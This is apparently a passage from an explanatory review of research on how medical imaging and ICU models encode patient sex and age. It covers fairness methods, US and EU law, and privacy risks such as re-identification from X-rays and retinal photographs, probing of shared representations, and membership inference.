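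A hospital buying a model usually has to choose before seeing how it performs locally. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for picking a model using only Boston data. They considered only models nearly as accurate as the best ordinary one. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap between groups was at the new site than the fairest available model's, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. Picking the model whose representation held the least information about the attribute worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, the adversarial method designed to remove all information about the group gave the smallest gaps on average.

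The advantage is hard to judge from the published statistics. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 settings cannot produce. The researchers probably ran the test on their 1,000 resampled averages as if each were a separate observation, which would make the p-values shrink as resamples are added. In the university's own account, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO. In the same account, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients, and to train on their own data when they have enough.

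### Moving sex into a separate compartment

Liao and Voldman found that ICU data contain a lot of information about patients. They then designed a method called STEER, which separates out this information so that users can discard it.

STEER is based on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the patient's measurements into a short list of numbers for each hour and a decoder is trained to rebuild the measurements from that list. Liao and Voldman split each list into b, a single number reserved for the sensitive attribute, and z, which holds everything else. The SOFA forecast uses only z. After training, a hospital can delete b or overwrite it with noise. Unlike Weber and colleagues' projection, STEER does not need the recorded sex or age of new patients.

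Training maximises a sum of four terms:

L = (β/T) × reconstruction + α × prediction of the attribute − γ × dependence − θ × forecast error

The reconstruction term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the measurements and penalises the encoder if its outputs are far from a standard normal distribution. Dividing by T, the length of the stay, stops long stays from dominating. The prediction term rewards b for predicting the recorded sex, which makes b carry information about sex.

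The dependence term measures how closely z and b are related. Liao and Voldman estimate it with an adversary, a classifier that learns to distinguish real pairs of z and b from pairs in which the two are independent. If the classifier can only guess, z does not help predict b. The last term is the mean squared error of the SOFA forecast. The weights β, α, γ and θ balance the terms. Liao and Voldman fixed β at 0.0001 and both α and γ at 0.5, and tried several values of θ. They trained a separate model for each attribute.

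| Version | Forecast error, sex model | AUC for sex from b | Forecast error, age model | AUC for age from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1.91 | 0.828 | 1.91 | 0.837 |
| θ = 5 | 1.78 | 0.808 | 1.74 | 0.826 |
| θ = 10 | 1.73 | 0.806 | 1.87 | 0.834 |
| θ = 5, with division by T | 1.75 | 0.817 | 1.73 | 0.841 |
| No split, one network per task | 1.69 | 0.857 | 1.69 | 0.876 |

The versions with division by T, including a third model for race, raised the forecast error by only 2.4% to 4.1%, from 1.69 to between 1.73 and 1.76. A single model handling sex, age and race had a larger error, 1.90 at best. The error reached 2.91 when the researchers put ten times as much weight on predicting the attributes, and the extra weight hardly improved the prediction of sex.

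The extra error probably arises because the compression and the competing terms interfere with forecasting, not because the model loses sex or age. Liao and Voldman had already found that explicitly giving the network sex and age did not improve the SOFA forecast. Such interference would also explain why the error depends so much on θ.

The paper's main results do not show whether STEER removes sex from the forecast. Liao and Voldman define success as b predicting sex well and z forecasting SOFA well. They report the AUC for predicting sex from b, but not from z. A high AUC from b shows only that b contains information about sex, and z could still contain it.

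The dependence term discourages such a copy only indirectly. If b held everything the measurements reveal about sex and z were fully independent of b, sex could not be predicted from z. Neither condition clearly holds. The AUC from b was 0.817, compared with 0.857 from the raw measurements, so b misses some of the signal, which could be in z. The dependence term is also only one of four goals, and the adversary estimates it imperfectly. Training the kind of probe that Liao and Voldman used on their nine forecasting networks on z would show whether it still encodes sex. The main results also do not compare forecast errors between women and men, so the effect on fairness is unknown.

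### Scrambling the data before training

In *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention* (2024), Thakur, Zhu and colleagues at Oxford changed the ICU measurements themselves, so that hospitals could share records that nobody can read but neural networks can still learn from. They cut each variable's time series into four-hour pieces and scrambled each piece in one of two ways. The simpler method multiplies the four values by a random 4 × 4 matrix. The other feeds them into a small quantum circuit with random settings and records the output.

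They trained five kinds of network on the original and scrambled data to predict death (on MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2012, a public set of 8,000 ICU stays) or acute respiratory failure (on eICU). They then used a one-layer probe to predict the patient's sex from each network's representation. The table shows the average relative drops compared with networks trained on the original data.

| Dataset | Clinical task, quantum | Clinical task, random table | Sex, quantum | Sex, random table |
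|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3.5% | 15.3% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 22.7% | 28.2% |
| eICU | 2.1% | 12.5% | 23.1% | 31.1% |

Quantum scrambling clearly offers the better trade-off, reducing performance on the clinical task by 2% to 5%, compared with 12% to 22% for the random table. The drops in sex prediction are relative, however, so a 20% drop takes an AUC of 0.80 to 0.64, which is still well above chance.

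Scrambling also affects more than sex: probes for 25 illnesses got worse too, by 12.5% with the quantum circuit and 18.8% with the random table. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from distorted data, which leaves a network with little beyond what its task requires. For one network type, they estimated that the representations shared less information with the input after scrambling.

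The random table destroys no information, because almost any such table can be inverted. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a single record in both its original and scrambled forms could work out the table, and they do not consider this version irreversible. Networks they trained directly to predict sex from the scrambled data also did worse, by 14% to 24% with the quantum circuit and by 26% to 33% with the random table, so sex is harder to find in the scrambled data. A much larger network might still find it, and they list the lack of tests on foundation models as a shortcoming. They reported no test for age.

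### Whether a fair model must be blind to sex and age

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that sex and age need not be removed from models, and that removing them would not make a model fair.

If a representation contains no information about age, its values have the same distribution in older and younger patients, and so do the disease scores computed from them. With one cut-off, the software then flags the same share of each group. If 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones are sick, some errors are unavoidable. Software that flags 20% of each group, for example, misses the disease in at least 10 of every 100 older patients and wrongly flags at least 10 of every 100 younger ones. Petersen and colleagues cite a general result that the two groups' error rates, each measured as a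 share of the whole group, must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which here is 20 percentage points.

A milder requirement is that the representation have the same distribution for older and younger patients among the sick, and again among the healthy. This allows prevalence to differ by age and guarantees equal false negative and false positive rates. But it worsens calibration. In the worked example on unequal errors, a patient with the X-ray feature has a 54% chance of disease if older and 23% if younger, so a score that treats the two alike must be wrong for at least one of them. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off in their "No Finding" models.

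Both requirements also assume that a disease looks the same in every group. For example, breast tissue can hide part of the lungs, so a model should be less certain about some women's X-rays. Forcing the representations to match would erase that difference. It can even make a model treat similar patients differently. If older people have larger hearts on average, a network can only match the distributions for old and young patients by using age to rate a heart of a given size as more abnormal in a young patient than in an old one.

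A representation may be invariant to age in one dataset but not in another with different patients, so invariance depends on both the model and the dataset. Fairness, in the sense of equal error rates, does not require invariance. For example, a separate cut-off for each group can equalise error rates, and the layer that predicts disease may not use sex even when the representation contains it.

Petersen and colleagues also examine a stricter idea, that a prediction should stay the same if the patient were of the other sex and everything else were equal. It is hard to decide what "everything else" includes, because sex influences body shape, organ size, lifestyle and the way a disease develops. Changing all of these turns a woman's X-ray into a typical man's, and changing only some requires a causal model that nobody has for medical images.

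The MIT results from hospitals whose data were not used in development are the best available evidence for reducing how much models encode about sex and age. If representations that encode less tend to give fairer results at such hospitals, reducing the encoding has practical value, even though it does not guarantee fairness. This makes sense where the link between age and disease differs between hospitals, because a model that encodes little about age is less able to apply one hospital's age pattern at another.

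Petersen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Petersen and colleagues object to strict invariance, but concede that a gentler penalty on demographic information may help. They also concede that the resulting representations might work better for groups the model has not seen, though they doubted this because benchmark results had suggested the opposite. Adversarial training, as Yang and colleagues used it, is a gentler penalty of this kind. Yang and colleagues say that sex should influence predictions where it is a real cause, as in breast cancer, and leave it to the hospital to decide when age or race may serve as a proxy for something else. The evidence supports choosing the model that encodes less demographic information when models are otherwise similar.

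### Entering age and sex openly

Doctors use their patients' age and sex, and a model could too, by taking them as inputs alongside the image. Weber and colleagues recommend this where the attributes matter medically. They would first project age and sex out of the representation and then add them back as separate predictors, so that people can see how much each contributes.

The main advantage of a separate contribution is that it can be changed. In the worked example, age sets the starting odds of disease and the X-ray feature multiplies them. If the model keeps the two separate, the clinic where the disease is equally common at both ages can replace the starting odds with its own and get the right probability for everyone. The clinic can't make this replacement in a network that has learned to infer age from the pixels.

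Adding age as an input without removing it from the representation would not achieve this, because the network could still use the age information encoded there. The erasure tests showed that removal is imperfect, and it may also remove signs of disease that resemble ageing. Weber and colleagues did not test the combined model in their X-ray study. Adding age and sex as inputs will not always improve accuracy either, as Liao and Voldman's fusion test suggests for SOFA forecasts.

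Petersen and colleagues argue that a network that learns from the image can represent physical traits on a continuous scale, which may suit patients who do not fit the recorded categories. The researchers admit that this is an idealised picture. Their objection to recorded categories applies more to race and sex than to age, which is already a number.

### What the law asks

US law applies more clearly to models that take sex or age as an explicit input than to models that infer them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services published a new rule under it in the Federal Register (2024) on 6 May. One section of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include software that counts as a medical device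 and tools that guide diagnosis, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

The section forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through patient care decision support tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools have "input variables or factors that measure" a protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The quotation is from *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the federal regulations.

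A risk calculator that asks for the patient's age clearly falls under the duty to identify. An X-ray model that receives only an image probably does not, on an ordinary reading, because nobody enters an image to measure sex or age. A regulator could argue that an inferred age is a "factor", but the text does not state this. The general ban is not limited to tools with particular inputs, so it would cover unequal treatment by a model that infers age. But a hospital would first have to notice the unequal treatment, and the duty to identify is worded in terms of declared inputs.

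The rule was still in the regulations on 8 February 2026, the date of that reprint. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that changed priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made the government's intentions on enforcement "less clear".

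The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the FDA's approval process relied on the developer's own evidence and did not require tests on data from another source. Their results suggest that such evidence could show a model to be fair where the developer tested it without showing that it would be fair elsewhere.

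The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes most diagnostic software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must also state how well it performs for particular groups. Both requirements can apply even when a model infers a patient's age or sex instead of receiving it as an input. The Act does not forbid a model to encode either attribute. Its requirements for medical devices were not due to apply before August 2027.

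## What the findings mean for patient privacy

Hospitals remove names and other identifying details from X-rays, retinal photographs and intensive-care records before sharing them for research, but a recipient may still learn more than the hospital intended. Someone who has the image or record can use a neural network to predict the patient's sex and age. Someone who has only a representation of the data, or a trained model, may be able to extract sex, age or illnesses from it. A recipient may also work out who the patient is. This is by far the most serious risk, but it does not follow from the other two, because many people share any given sex and age.

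### What de-identification rules remove

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) stops applying to data once a hospital has de-identified them. Guidance from HHS, the federal health department, describes two ways to do this. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. It cuts dates to the year and ZIP codes to their first three digits, or to 000 if the area has 20,000 people or fewer. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the other method, a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is "very small", but the rule sets no numerical threshold for this.

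Sex is not among the 18 identifiers that a hospital must remove under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule. Ages up to 89 may also be kept, but older patients must be grouped as 90 or over. When a dataset includes sex and age, users learn nothing new from a network that predicts them. The predictions matter when the hospital has deliberately left sex and age out. Even then, they are unlikely to reveal the exact ages of the oldest patients, since age errors are largest in old people.

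The privacy rule does not restrict the use of de-identified data, so it does not stop a recipient from predicting sex or comparing images. A hospital can restrict both in a data use agreement.

European law uses a test rather than a list to decide whether data are anonymous. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) reports that new guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other records of the same person, or infer information about them. According to *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, the EU's Court of Justice has added that whether data are anonymous depends on the means of re-identification reasonably available, and may differ from one holder to another. An X-ray could therefore be anonymous when a university holds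 it but personal data when held by a hospital that has the patient's other X-rays.

On a strict reading, almost any adult chest X-ray would fail the inference criterion, because networks can predict the patient's sex from it. It is unclear whether regulators would apply the criterion so strictly to a trait shared by half the population.

### How little sex and age identify alone

Suppose a dataset covers 100,000 patients, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 60 years. Knowing that a patient is a woman leaves 50,000 candidates. If a network predicts that she is 60 and we keep everyone aged 57 to 63, a window of seven years, about 5,800 remain (50,000 × 7/60).

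Even this is optimistic, because if the network's errors average three years and follow a bell curve, her true age lies outside that window about a third of the time. A window that includes 95% of patients must span about 15 years, which leaves more than 12,000 candidates.

The danger comes from combining sex and age with other data. If one patient in 100 lives in the woman's ZIP area, the 5,800 candidates shrink to 58. If she also has a diagnosis shared by one patient in 50, about one candidate is left, assuming these facts are unrelated. HHS points out that even a unique record does not reveal a name. The attacker also needs a source with names, such as a voter register, and a way to link the two.

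HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code uniquely identify about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code uniquely identify more than half. The difference comes from the exact birth date and the finer ZIP code, and a network cannot determine either from an X-ray. Its age estimates are also less precise than the year of birth, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to publish.

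### Matching two images of the same person

An image poses a greater privacy risk than the sex and age predicted from it, because anatomy differs from person to person and can identify the patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same patient. The network processes both images with the same weights and compares the results. The researchers describe an attacker who has a named patient's X-ray and searches a public dataset for a match. A match would link the name to whatever the dataset lists, such as diagnoses and treatment dates.

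A neural network that judges whether two chest X-rays come from the same patient reached an AUC of 0.994 on 100,000 pairs from the NIH dataset, half of them matching. It recognised 92.9% of the matching pairs and rejected 98.2% of the others. New diseases in the later image made almost no difference. A version tuned differently recognised 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken 12 years apart. Heat maps highlighted the ribs, collarbones and outline of the lungs, so removing sex and age from the images would probably not prevent matching.

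Accuracy measured on balanced pairs overstates how well the attack would work in a dataset with few matching images. If one of 1,000 X-rays showed the right person, the network would usually find it but would also flag about 18 others, so only about one in 20 flagged images would be correct. An attacker does better by taking the most similar image, which belonged to the same patient in 99.6% of searches in the NIH data and in up to 94.4% in datasets from other sources. But this test assumes that the dataset contains another image of the person, and an attacker may not know whether it does.

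Radiologists are much worse at recognizing patients from their X-rays. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, showed 33 radiologists ten chest X-rays each. At least a day later, each radiologist saw 12 more, six of which were follow-up images of the same patients. The radiologists said they remembered half of the repeated patients and 20% of the new ones. They correctly recalled the patient's pseudonym or position in the series in only 1.3% of the readings. At these rates, if one patient in a set of 1,000 X-rays were familiar, a radiologist's feeling of recognition would be right about once in 400 times.

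Retinal photographs can be matched about as well as X-rays. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) built a system to find photographs filed under the wrong patient. They trained it on 227,004 images from a long-running study in Rotterdam, treating each eye as a separate identity. For held-out eyes from that study, the system ranked the correct eye first in 99.7% of searches. It did so in 97.2% of searches in UK Biobank, where the test used 2,254 people photographed at two visits, and in 97.6% in AREDS, a US study of age-related eye disease. The system also helped experts find mislabelled images in all three collections.

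Cropping the photographs offers little protection. Azizi, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, used 30,836 photographs of 4,500 patients. Their AUC for matching was 0.992 with the whole photograph, 0.989 with the optic disc and a rim of retina around it, and 0.969 with little more than the disc. They stress that an attacker can identify someone from a photograph only with another picture of the same eye that has a name attached.

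Authorities disagree about whether retinal images are biometric identifiers. US privacy rules do not explicitly list them as such, according to Azizi and colleagues. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating them as biometric identifiers in clinical research. It argues that image quality varies and that the retina changes with age, disease and treatment. The newer results weaken both arguments, because the Rotterdam photographs came from several cameras over three decades and many people in AREDS had macular degeneration. An EU data protection working party, by contrast, lists retinal patterns as biometric data, according to *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

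If US regulators counted retinal photographs as biometric identifiers, hospitals could no longer release them under Safe Harbor and would need an expert's certificate instead.

### What shared representations reveal

Instead of images, a hospital might share representations, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the images, hoping that they are anonymous. Bajar and colleagues tested this anonymity on brain scans from two Alzheimer's disease studies, with 150 and 69 participants. They assumed that an attacker has the released representations, the public network that produced them and some other brain scans. The attacker runs the network on a scan of a known person and looks for the most similar released representation.

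With the riskiest of the five networks tested, the closest match came from the same person in more than 90% of searches in the larger study. In the smaller study, the highest rate was 99%. None of the networks had been trained to recognise people. These rates would probably fall with more patients, because it is harder to find one person among the tens of thousands in a large X-ray dataset than among 69 or 150.

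An attacker can infer sex without matching anyone, by training a probe on representations of other people whose sex is known. Bajar and colleagues predicted recorded sex this way with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of up to 90.9% in the larger study and 95.5% in the smaller.

Representations of ICU records also reveal illnesses, which most patients care more about keeping private than their sex or age. The table gives the AUCs for four illnesses that Liao and Voldman predicted from their nine forecasting networks.

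| Illness | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Severe liver disease | 0.916–0.941 | 0.837–0.894 |
| Kidney disease | 0.889–0.916 | 0.790–0.832 |
| Heart failure | 0.797–0.833 | 0.686–0.766 |
| Diabetes | 0.765–0.814 | 0.766–0.870 |

Thakur and colleagues used networks trained to predict death to identify 25 disorders, and got a lower average AUC of about 0.7. Networks trained to recognise the disorders did about as well. Some of the disorders, such as chronic kidney disease, had almost no association with death among these patients, so the networks trained to predict death had kept information they hardly needed. Scrambling the data before training made the disorders harder to predict, but not impossible.

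The attacker still needs the patient's measurements or representations to run the probe. Anyone who has the measurements can predict the illnesses slightly better from those directly. The extra risk arises when a hospital shares representations but not the measurements or diagnoses.

### Whether a model reveals who was in its training data

A model can also reveal information about the patients in its training data, even if no representations are shared. Networks tend to make slightly more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

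Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, explain that the harm in revealing that someone was in a model's training data depends on whose data it was trained on. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, membership reveals that the person had cancer. If it was trained on a general population, revealing membership may be harmless. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) likewise argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, especially if the training data were de-identified. The attacker usually has to know a good deal about the person already.

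Knolle and colleagues audited seven medical datasets by training 200 models on random halves of the patients in each. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost perfect. Larger networks exposed more people. For skin images, the share of patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more rose from zero with the smallest network to one in ten with a much larger one. Some emergency patients were exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

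The most exposed records came disproportionately from groups that were small in the training data. In the emergency dataset, patients on Medicaid were more than twice as common among these records as in the data overall. This might suggest that a model exposes patients because it encodes their personal characteristics.

Askari and Golnari tested that idea directly in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. For each foundation model, they trained 200 small disease classifiers on its frozen representations of 10,500 CheXpert patients. Each classifier used a random half of the patients, and every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 of the 200 classifiers.

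For each X-ray, they scored how strongly every classifier favoured the correct labels. They then compared the scores from classifiers that had trained on the image with those from classifiers that had not:

θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the two sets of scores and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The result is an AUC. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, θ is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The highest θ among a patient's images was the measure of that patient's vulnerability.

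The researchers also measured encoding for each patient, as the probability that a probe assigned to the patient's true sex, race or age group, corrected for how common that group was. They then correlated encoding with vulnerability, adjusting for the number of images, the number of findings, how unusual the patient's representation was and the size of the group. They decided in advance to treat a correlation as practically zero if its whole uncertainty range lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

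All 72 correlations on CheXpert met this standard, and all were between −0.035 and 0.035. On the NIH data, 22 of 28 met it. The other six all concerned age, and in each, patients whose age was encoded more strongly were slightly less exposed.

The results for age are more informative than those for sex. The probe predicts sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's representations, so its confidence must have been near the maximum for almost every patient, which leaves little real variation in confidence to correlate with anything else.

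Comparing the three foundation models gives a different picture. The one that encoded most about sex and age also leaked most.

| Foundation model | Attack AUC, simple classifier | Attack AUC, larger classifier | Patients with θ of 0.9 or more, larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.568 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | 0.653 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.694 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Askari and Golnari suggest that richer representations may both encode more about patients and make individual images easier to memorise, in which case neither would cause the other.

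Erasing sex, race and age from RAD-DINO's representations barely changed the attack AUC, which supports this reading. The AUC went from 0.694 to 0.695 with the simple classifier and from 0.907 to 0.913 with the larger one. However, the erasure was incomplete, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the information were fully removed.

How the classifier was trained mattered far more. With RAD-DINO, the larger classifier reached an attack AUC of 0.907 after 30 passes through the data but only 0.694 after five, and it detected disease equally well both times. Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person can influence the model. In their tests, stronger versions reduced the exposure of individual patients. These measures address a leak that would remain even if sex and age were removed.

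### When the predicted sex contradicts the record

Predicting sex from an X-ray could reveal that a patient is transgender if the predicted sex differs from the gender in their record. An insurer, an employer or hospital staff they had not told could then find out. A prediction could also point to an intersex variation that the patient does not know about. Thakur and colleagues write that gender is not sensitive information, which is reasonable for most patients, whose sex is obvious to anyone who meets them, but not for these patients.

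How often this would happen depends on how accurate the network is. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 patients have a recorded sex that differs from what their bodies suggest, and that a network flags 90% of them as mismatches. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 180 of these patients and about 1,000 others, so about 15% of the flags are correct. With an error rate of 0.1%, which the best chest X-ray result roughly implies, nearly two thirds are correct. With ICU time series, where about 22% of predictions would be wrong, fewer than one in 100 flags would be correct, and the rest would cast doubt on accurate records. Greater accuracy therefore exposes these patients more, because a flag is more likely to be correct.

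Hospitals could unintentionally harm transgender patients when using software that checks for mixed-up images. If the sex predicted from an image differs from the patient's recorded sex, the software might treat this as a filing error, and staff might then delay the patient's diagnosis, question them about the mismatch or "correct" their record. Even if a mismatch is a useful warning of a mix-up, it should prompt a check of the image's origin, not a change to the patient's recorded sex.

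It is hard to say what networks would predict for transgender and intersex patients. Hormone treatment and surgery can change the breast shadow on a chest X-ray but have little effect on an adult's ribs and shoulder blades, so the prediction may depend on which of these a network uses. Most studies compare predictions with a binary sex label and do not report results for transgender or intersex people separately. Korot's single photograph from a person whose genetic and recorded sex differed and Dieck's photographs of women with Turner syndrome are too little evidence to draw conclusions from.
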